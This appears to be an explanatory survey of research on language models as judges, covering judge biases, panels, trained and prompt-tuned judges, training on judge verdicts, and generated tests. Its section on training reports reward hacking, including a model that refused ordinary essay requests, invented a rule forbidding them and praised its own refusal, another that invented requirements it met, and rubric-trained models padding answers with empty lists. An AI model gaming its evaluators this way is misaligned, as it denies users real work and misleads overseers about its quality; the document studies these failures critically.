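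Combining step-by-step reasoning, a five-part rubric and both answer orders produced the largest gains in overall agreement. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. These rates include ties, so the comparable 2023 figure is GPT-4's 66%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Flash finished slightly ahead of every frontier judge and cost about a tenth of a cent per verdict, compared with 1.5 cents for Claude.

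On LLMBar, however, the same combination cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Reasoning on its own was safer, raising Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and never reducing a judge's score on either benchmark. A team can use reasoning alone by default, but should test anything more elaborate on its own labelled examples first.

### Self-preference

If a judge gives high marks to its own model's replies, the judge may be biased or the replies may be good. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and the early Claude model gave its own a rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers left open whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without making it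 better or worse, which is difficult.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, got round this problem by comparing judges with each other. Twelve models that can read images each wrote captions for 4,500 pictures, and then each model scored all the captions, including its own. The average scores form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They rescaled every column to the same mean and spread to remove differences between strict and lenient judges, then did the same to every row to remove differences between good and bad writers. After that, the cell in which a model judges itself shows how much higher or lower it rates its own captions than the other judges do.

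Suppose that after the first step a model scores its own captions at 2 and the other eleven judges score them at about 1. The captions are above average, since all twelve judges score them that way, but the model's own score is about a point higher than the other judges' scores justify.

All twelve models favoured their own captions. The small open model InternVL2.5-8B had the strongest self-preference, at 3.02 standard deviations, which is close to the maximum possible with twelve judges. This score measures how far a judge stands out from the rest, not how many points it adds to its own work, so a team can't simply subtract it. The method also treats the other judges' opinion as the true quality, so if a model noticed a real strength in its captions that the others missed, this would count as bias.

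Some related models also favoured each other. LLaVA-1.5, for example, preferred captions from other LLaVA models, perhaps because they share components and training data. Replacing a model as its own judge with another from the same family may therefore not remove the bias. Self-preference may be less consistent in text. Soumik used 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers and found that judges didn't consistently prefer answers from their own family, though the answers may also have differed in quality.

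As a remedy, Koyama and colleagues selected several of the twelve judges and combined their scores in a weighted average. This panel favored particular models less than single judges did and maintained its performance as an evaluator. The experiment used one-sentence captions and mostly small models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is when a frontier model grades long replies.

### Which tasks judges grade well

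Judges do best when they can compare a reply with a known answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer. It made this mistake even on a problem it could solve when asked separately. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem without seeing the answers and then received its own solution as a reference. The refund judge could work the same way, by deciding from the policy and the order record whether a refund is due before it reads the reply.

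A judge may not use the evidence it is given. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about images, then score them again with each image replaced by a black rectangle. A careful judge should lower its score, because it can no longer check the answer. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 91% of the largest possible reduction, Claude Opus 4.5 by 68% and GPT-5.1 by 19%. The shop could run a similar check by giving its judge another customer's order record and seeing whether the verdicts change.

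*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison for specialist subjects and ordinary chat. It tested three of the cheaper 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on texts that people had already graded. The last column of the table below shows how often one human rater matched the average of the others.

| Texts | Type of criterion | Judges' accuracy | One rater against the others |
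|---|---|---|---|
| Students' chemistry answers | Yes or no | 76–79% | – |
| Chatbot replies about health | Yes or no | 70–80% | – |
| Essays by learners of English | Graded | 14–30% | 51% |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | Mostly graded | 47–57% | 65% |
| Single turns in a dialogue | Mostly graded | 58–61% | 64% |
| Long answers to questions asked online | Graded | 65–72% | 55% |

Rows with different scales aren't comparable, because a lucky guess is more likely with two options than with five. The judges did worst on the essays, where they were much too strict. Human raters put 36% of their grades in the top two levels, while no LLM judge put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. The same could happen at the shop if its reviewers forgive a clumsy sentence and nobody has told the judge to.

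The good result on long answers is less impressive because knowing only whether ChatGPT or a person had written an answer was enough to predict 68% of the grades. On HelpSteer2, a collection of graded assistant replies, the three judges matched people 39% to 55% of the time, while making the same guess every time would have matched 60%. Results were broadly similar with more reasoning effort and with more expensive models from the same companies. The results give some support to Husain and Shankar's advice to prefer yes-or-no criteria, though the texts with yes-or-no criteria also differed in subject.

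### Expert judgement without a right answer

The hardest case is a question whose answer even experts can't look up. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

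At first, one researcher's preference matched those of others only 53% of the time. The figure rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels on 77% of these.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the nineteen models, matched the human verdict on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, and the other models all fell within that range, so luck may account for part of Fable 5's lead. But its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it rose similarly in a separate test in which the model scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with extra effort in both tests.

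The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, deleting the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they learned crude rules from these examples, such as which techniques a given researcher likes.

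A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a proper chance. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The objection is fair if the 60% is read as a limit on what models can do. It also casts doubt on the labels, since ten minutes is not long to decide whether months of research would be worthwhile. A more basic problem is that the 92 pairs are the ones experts were most likely to agree on. For most other pairs, experts may have no settled opinion for a judge to match.

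### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch found something close to the second case. Besides the three LLM judges, they tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no explanation. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria, 242 of the three LLM judges' 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been unrelated, about 50% would have matched, even allowing for the judges' shared tendency to grade harshly. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because human raters had often disagreed about the same items. But the median of several judges did not clearly beat the best single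 judge in any condition.

Another arrangement, called a cascade, uses a cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to a more expensive judge. Shared errors again limited the benefit. With Jev as the cheap judge and the three LLM judges as the expensive ones, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. On most of the collections, though, a cascade could match the best LLM judge's accuracy for less than half the cost.

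These results fit with the success of the caption panel. Each model in that panel favoured its own captions, so averaging cancelled much of the bias. Averaging can't cancel a mistake that all the judges make, such as grading learners' essays too harshly. A panel is therefore worth paying for when a team compares models from several companies and worries about self-preference, but it is a poor substitute for human labels.

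### Trained judges

A team with many labelled examples can train a judge for its task instead of prompting a general model. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Perplexity's Decider, an open model trained on about 626,000 labelled examples. It was significantly more accurate than the LLM judges in 8 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 5, and the LLM judges cost at least 18 times as much. On the learners' essays, Decider matched the human grade 47% to 51% of the time, depending on how the researchers phrased the question, so at its best it did about as well as a human rater. Its lead on HelpSteer2 is weaker evidence, because its training data included labels from that collection.

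A trained judge can go out of date, however, because the models it grades keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. The training answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Across three judge models and three training methods, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points on the newer models' answers.

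Part of this fall may occur because a strong model's wrong answers are harder for any judge to spot, whether it was trained on old answers or new ones. A fairer measure compares judges trained on old answers with judges trained on new ones, using the same new test answers for both. By this measure, fresh training data added between 0.3 and 7.6 points. Judges trained on new answers also graded old ones fairly well, so a retrained judge doesn't lose much of its ability to grade earlier versions. The judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the same models wrote the answers.

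### Tuning the prompt to human labels

Rewriting the judge's prompt until its verdicts match human labels is cheaper than training, and Husain's judge for Honeycomb passed 90% agreement this way. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) automated the process for conversations much like the refund assistant's. The data came from 600 German and English e-commerce chats that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge graded 500 turns in sequence. At six points, a program used the human ratings so far to revise the judge's rubric, add worked examples to its prompt, or do both.

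Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings after turn 214 to imitate a change in the shop's customers. In one run, GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and a stronger model rewrote its rubric. Before the change, the tuned judge was off by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, 58% less than with the original prompt. Just after the change, it was off by 0.66 points, 12% more than with the original prompt. By the end, further tuning had reduced its error to 25% below the original prompt's.

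Other tuning methods lost less of their improvement after the change. One that chose worked examples for the open model Gemma 4 gave a smaller improvement at first, about 40%, but kept nearly all of it. Retuning GPT-5.4-nano's rubric as soon as its recent errors grew too large, instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the average error over the whole sequence from 0.53 to 0.47.

A real shop would probably see smaller gains, because the program received an accurate human rating immediately after every turn, whereas a shop's labels would be late and patchy. The experiment still gives a reason to keep labelling a few recent conversations after the judge has passed its first test, because a tuned prompt can become worse than an untuned one even if the judge model doesn't change.

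### Agreement and improvement

None of these experiments tested whether following a judge's advice improves an AI system. A judge that closely agrees with human verdicts can still rank two versions of a system incorrectly, and judges have missed fixes prompted by user feedback.

Measuring results instead of opinions can give a very different picture of a model's judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a research problem and let them choose experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. It then compared how much computing power the models and human experts needed to reach the same score. On eight tasks, the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the TASTE result, because TASTE tests a different skill, judging which proposals are worth pursuing at all. But TASTE can't show whether the proposals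 that experts preferred would have led to better research, because nobody carried them out.

A judge's score can rise sharply without a matching change in ability. In an early example, Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 high-quality conversations. GPT-4's average grade for the model's MT-Bench answers rose from 2.7 to 5.9 out of 10, but the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test rose only from 35% to 37%. The training taught the model to answer in a style that GPT-4 graded higher, but added very little of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

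## Experiments that train models on a judge's verdicts

GPT-4 graded that LLaMA model, but the grades were not used to train it. When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, it shifts toward whatever the judge rewards, including behavior that the judge's developers never checked.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

The model in training writes several replies to the same prompt, and the judge scores them. Suppose four replies to the blender customer score 8, 6, 5 and 5 out of 10. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average, 6, and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.2, which gives +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the wording of the first reply more likely and the wording of the last two less likely. If the judge is two points too harsh on every reply, these results stay the same because the average also falls by two. But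 if the judge adds a point for a confident tone, confident replies score higher relative to the rest of the group, and the model learns to sound more confident.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of responses, a winner and a loser for each prompt. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was in the starting model. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts can also supply the scores.

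### AI feedback and self-rewarding models

An early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. As Lambert describes it, a model first revised its own answers to fit a list of written principles and was trained on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers using a principle, and its choices became preference data. This second step gave the method its name, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

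Anthropic's project mixed AI verdicts with human ones and didn't compare them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one small model on verdicts from the larger PaLM 2 L and another on human verdicts, and asked people to rate the results. The baseline was a model that had learned from example summaries but received no feedback. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between AI and human feedback wasn't statistically significant in either task. On prompts that invited harmful answers, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's and 64% of the baseline's.

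The judge didn't have to be larger than the model it trained. When the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time. In the dialogue task, the same model served as the judge and the starting point for training. It scored replies directly from 1 to 10, and people preferred the trained model's replies 66% of the time. Direct scoring also avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the early replies of the model being trained and become less reliable as its replies change.

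Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Llama 2 70B and a few thousand human-written examples. In each round, the model wrote four replies to each new prompt and gave each one a score out of 5 three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair for DPO, and the newly trained model wrote and graded the next round's replies. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% before the first round of self-grading, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. GPT-4 decided the winners, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings.

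The gains didn't extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests that the training mostly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off, and a follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), found signs of this in the judge. In that study, the model also graded its own judgments to become a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 57.7% in the first round to 66.6% in the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), once the judge stops improving, so does the feedback, and further training leads to reward hacking.

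### A stronger judge as the gold standard

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a second measurement that the training doesn't use. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as correct. They had it grade about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its grades. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train three small models for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded those models on 1,000 new prompts during training.

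Liu and colleagues tried non-reasoning judges of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models they trained eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The gold standard's scores rose early in training, then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

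With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both curves rose. The gold standard's scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold standard's scores eventually declined.

The agreement figures below measure how closely each judge matched the gold standard before anyone trained a model on its verdicts. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

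| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold standard's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold standard's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low while the judge's own scores rose |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

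A team choosing a judge by agreement alone would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, and its model would have hacked the reward.

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to score well without doing the task. The model declined the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added text praising its own refusal. It did this even when asked for an ordinary short essay. The gold-standard judge gave such replies high marks, although its instructions already told it to penalise text written to win a high score. More specific warnings didn't help.

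The trick also worked on a judge that had no role in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. In creative writing, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained on a reasoning judge's pairwise comparisons, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, just behind OpenAI's o3. The second model had learned a different trick. It made up requirements that its own answer met and added them to the user's request.

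The experiment therefore shows only that reasoning judges produce models that gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, scores highly, not that they produce better models, and by the end those scores were badly wrong. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on the gold standard's reasoning also learns to make its mistakes, so the same tricks earn undeserved high scores from both. The result for the 8B judge that never saw that reasoning fits this explanation, because the tricks that raised its scores did not raise the gold standard's. GPT-4.1 is only a partly independent check, since OpenAI made it too. Human grades at several points in training would have shown whether the reasoning judges helped before the tricks appeared.

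If the training judge's score rises while the gold standard's falls, something has probably gone wrong. But if both rise, the model may have improved or may have learned to produce answers that both judges overrate, so two rising curves don't confirm an improvement.

### Rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, the judge checks specific criteria instead of giving an overall impression, but a wrong reply can still earn part of the reward. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets. Suppose the refund rubric gives 5 points for the right decision, 3 for citing the policy and 2 for empathy. A kind reply that cites the policy but wrongly denies the refund earns 5 out of 10.

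In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking whether its answers met the criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72%, while Sonnet's had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%. The science answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

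If Sonnet is a consistently harsher grader, its whole curve would be lower, but that wouldn't explain why its curve fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues accept that Sonnet's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the empty lists make that explanation less likely here.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. The judge grades all replies to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. With about half the criteria left out, the science score ended near 53% instead of 46%. The peak scores changed much less, from 67.5% to 69.8% in science and from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine. A team that stopped training at the peak would therefore get most of the benefit without the remedy, but finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used for training.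 Sonnet graded only the checkpoints because it cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

A better training judge reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as training judges, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference panel. For criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied since the last checkpoint, the paper measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion.

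The rubric caused the rest of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the medical model trained on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts with the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise.

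About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding replies for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to penalising errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The imbalance is consistent with the longer, less accurate answers, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a better-balanced rubric would have prevented them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training begins, whereas leaving out criteria happens during training.

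The panel also consists of language models. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, and requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the panel less likely to overcount errors. But the panel would miss any mistake its members share with the training judge.

### Choosing between prompts

Using a judge to choose between prompts is less risky than training a model on the judge's verdicts, partly because a person can read the winning prompt before deploying it.

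Selection can go wrong even when the scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) scored outputs with fixed code, such as a check that a reply contained a citation. He tested five prompts with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents, and following instructions.

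Adding general-purpose rules to Qwen's prompt raised its extraction passes from 4 to 22 out of 30, but cut its passes on document answers from 26 to 9. The same rules raised Llama's passes on document answers from 19 to 22. With a longer set of improved instructions, Qwen passed all 30 extraction tests, but its passes on document answers fell from 26 to 16.

That last case would mislead a team that looked only at the total. With the longer instructions, Qwen's passes across all three tasks rose from 50 to 65 out of 90, but its passes on the document task fell from 26 to 9, a serious step backwards for a product that answers questions from documents. Commey's experiment is small, with two old models, one run per case and test cases made from templates. Its document checks looked for citations and expected terms but did not verify that the answers were faithful to the source. Still, the fall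 is too large to be chance, and it is a good reason to score each task separately. Using a judge in place of the code would have added the judge's own errors to the problem of a misleading total.

### Why training breaks a usable judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

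Noise largely averages out over many replies. Bias affects a comparison only if it differs between the systems, and it will often be similar for two versions of the refund assistant that nobody built to score well with the judge. But training raises the sum in whatever way is easiest. At first that may well be by improving quality, which would explain why the two curves start out together. Once most replies apply the policy correctly, their refund decisions have little room to improve, so bias is the main thing left to increase. A model that then fills its replies with whatever the judge favours can end up making them worse.

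Training also exposes weaknesses in a judge that a comparison of prompts would almost never reveal. Suppose one reply in 100,000 contains a phrase that earns full marks regardless of content. A team comparing five prompts on 200 messages each would have a 1% chance of seeing it, and one such reply would move a pass rate by only half a point. Liu and colleagues' training runs produced more than a million replies, so about a dozen would contain the phrase. Each would score above its group's average, so the algorithm would make the phrase more likely, and it would soon stop being rare. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than picking the best of several sampled replies does.

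A judge's agreement rate is measured on ordinary replies, so it is a poor guide to these cases. Before training, the judge GPT-4o-mini matched the majority of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 83% of medical criteria, a rate many teams would accept. Training then concentrated the model's new gains in the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged incorrectly. An automated search over thousands of prompts could plausibly do the same on a smaller scale, since it also keeps whatever scores well.

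Holding back some prompts for testing doesn't solve the problem, because a model that has learned to exploit the judge also does so on new prompts. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues trained without a reasoning judge reached the maximum score on prompts they had never seen. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The team has to hold back a source of verdicts, such as people or a judge from another company, and consult it during training.

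Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same replies were when the model couldn't see it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the judge's score kept rising. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The gap wouldn't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric it was given.

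## Experiments on generated tests and training data

A judge can grade only the replies it receives, so its results also depend on which messages the team chose for the test. When a language model writes those messages, the test can give misleading results.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the shop wants to know what share of customers its assistant will serve correctly, the test has to be as difficult as the real work. If it only wants to choose between two versions, both scores can be too high as long as the better version still scores higher. A test for finding bugs doesn't need realistic scores, provided it reveals failures that nobody had noticed.

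### Comparing generated and human-written tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-made reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can reason about the quantities in a passage. Both include slightly altered versions of the same material, so that a model can't succeed by matching keywords. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In an altered version, the guitar burns too. For both versions, the model is asked whether he could use the guitar afterwards.

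The original instructions for human question-writers gave poor results with GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers developed their own prompts and used further model calls to filter out bad questions. In the end, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated items with human-written ones and often preferred the generated ones.

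Gill and colleagues then removed invalid and ambiguous items and gave both versions of each test to five models. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, but their ranking was the same on both versions. On CondaQA, the ranking changed, and GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions, with 70%, but first on the generated ones, with 84%. Llama 3.3 went from first to last on a stricter measure, which gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for all four versions of its passage.

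The samples were small. The percentages on the stricter measure imply about 44 groups of passages, so chance could explain some of the reshuffling. The comparison on DROP was also slightly unfair, because its creators had kept only questions that an older model couldn't answer, and the generated version had no such filter. Even so, the experiment shows that a question can follow every guideline and still be too easy, which a check for validity won't reveal.

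Basing generated questions on real documents may help them rank models in the same order as human-written questions do. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had a model list the topics in each section of a document, then write a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. They used passages from twelve existing question sets so they could compare the generated questions with human-written ones about the same texts. Thirteen models answered both sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions written by a mix of five models, the two rankings correlated at 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For open-ended questions, the correlation was 0.61.

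The higher figure may overstate how well the method works. Most of the human-written questions had no answer options, so a language model wrote the incorrect options for them too, which made the two multiple-choice tests more alike. The thirteen models also ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1, and a test that can distinguish those two may still miss the difference between last week's version of a refund assistant and this week's.

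The results also depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4.1-mini's were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Longer questions tended to be easier, perhaps because the extra detail steers a model towards the answer. Majurski and Matuszek also used six open textbooks to imitate parts of MMLU-Pro, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with the original's. They read 120 of these questions and found 111 fully correct. At that error rate, even a perfect model could lose 7.5 points to faulty questions.

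Two experiments from 2026 found the same pattern of inflated scores. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) used 62,899 generated documents with known subjects to rank 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. This ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with one based on passages from old books and 0.77 with one based on real library records. The rankings from the two human-written collections had a correlation of 0.96 with each other.

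The scores themselves didn't carry over. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 out of 1 on the generated documents, but 0.51 on the book passages and 0.56 on the library records. One likely reason is that 19% of the generated documents named their own subject in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the book passages. Deleting these names lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking.

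Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR-E*, tried to make generated questions harder. Their system removes questions that are too similar, and a model can also rewrite the rest to be more difficult. They compared the results with Mintaka, a human-made set of general questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers out of 10:

| English questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 8.17 | 5.69 |
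| Generated, similar questions removed | 9.14 | 7.33 |
| Generated, similar questions removed, rewritten to be harder | 8.74 | 6.78 |

Across both models and two languages, answers to the harder questions still scored about 0.6 points too high on average. A close match can also be misleading. On the Italian questions, Llama's average was almost the same on both tests, 4.35 and 4.28, but only because its lower accuracy score on the generated test was offset by a higher relevance score.

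A team can therefore use generated tests to choose between clearly different systems, ideally with a check against some human-written questions. It shouldn't treat the pass rate as an estimate of how often the system will succeed with real users.

### What generated tests do well

Suppose the shop hasn't launched its assistant yet. A model writes ten versions of a customer's message about returning a blender, combining two reasons (faulty, or sealed and unwanted) with five delivery dates (29, 31, 40, 364 and 366 days ago). Code works out the right decision for each version, so the answer key doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the policy.

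An assistant that applies the 30-day limit to everything answers seven of the ten messages correctly. It fails on the faulty blenders delivered 31, 40 and 364 days ago, and this pattern identifies the bug. It might take months to find such a clear comparison in real mail. But the test's 30% failure rate doesn't measure how many customers the bug will affect. If only one customer in fifty reports a fault between day 31 and day 365, it will affect 2%. The ten messages also don't show how the assistant would handle a customer who writes only "dead again!!" and attaches a photo.

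The same control over details can separate features that usually occur together. In real libraries, a document's subject and style are related, so a model might identify the subject from the style alone. SHELF includes documents whose style doesn't reveal their subject, such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology.

Generated tests can also be newer than the models they evaluate. If a model was trained on a test, a high score may reflect memorisation. Bommarito cites GSM1k, a new set of maths problems built to match an older one, on which accuracy was up to eight points lower. All of SHELF's documents are newer than the embedding models in its ranking, and its software can generate another set after a future model's training ends. New documents rule out memorised answers, but their style may still favour some models.

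Running code can check programming tasks without relying on a model's opinion. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn existing Python exercises into easier, similar and harder ones. For example, an exercise about adding up a list of numbers became one about a list that could contain other lists at any depth. GPT-4o also wrote a solution and tests, then revised them until the solution passed or the attempts ran out. The researchers read 100 exercises from each of six sets and found that 96% to 98% were correct. This human check was necessary because a solution can pass its tests even when neither matches the exercise.

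Garg and colleagues also found that filtering made the exercises less novel, probably because GPT-4o was more likely to fail the unusual ones. This may be one reason generated tests are often easy, since keeping only the problems a model can solve removes the hardest ones.

*DATA SWARMS* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write difficult tests. It started with several question-writing models and repeatedly moved each one's weights towards the best versions found so far and away from the worst, with some randomness. A version counted as better if the strongest model taking its test scored lower. On school maths problems, the strongest model's error rate rose from 7% on the existing questions to 29% on the new ones. But wrong answer keys also lower scores, so this search can reward faulty questions as well as hard ones, and a team using it needs to check the answers separately.

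### Tests of behaviour

Some problems, such as giving in to angry customers, are habits that show up over a whole conversation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that writes tests for a behaviour, using the researcher's description of it and, optionally, example conversations. One model works out what to look for and invents scenarios, each with a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. Another plays the user and supplies the results of any tools. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

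Nobody knows how often a model really shows a given behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known differences. They gave Claude models secret instructions to behave in one of ten unusual ways, and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

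They also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared these scores with those of eleven judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. These two had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's prompts by correcting mistakes those models made.

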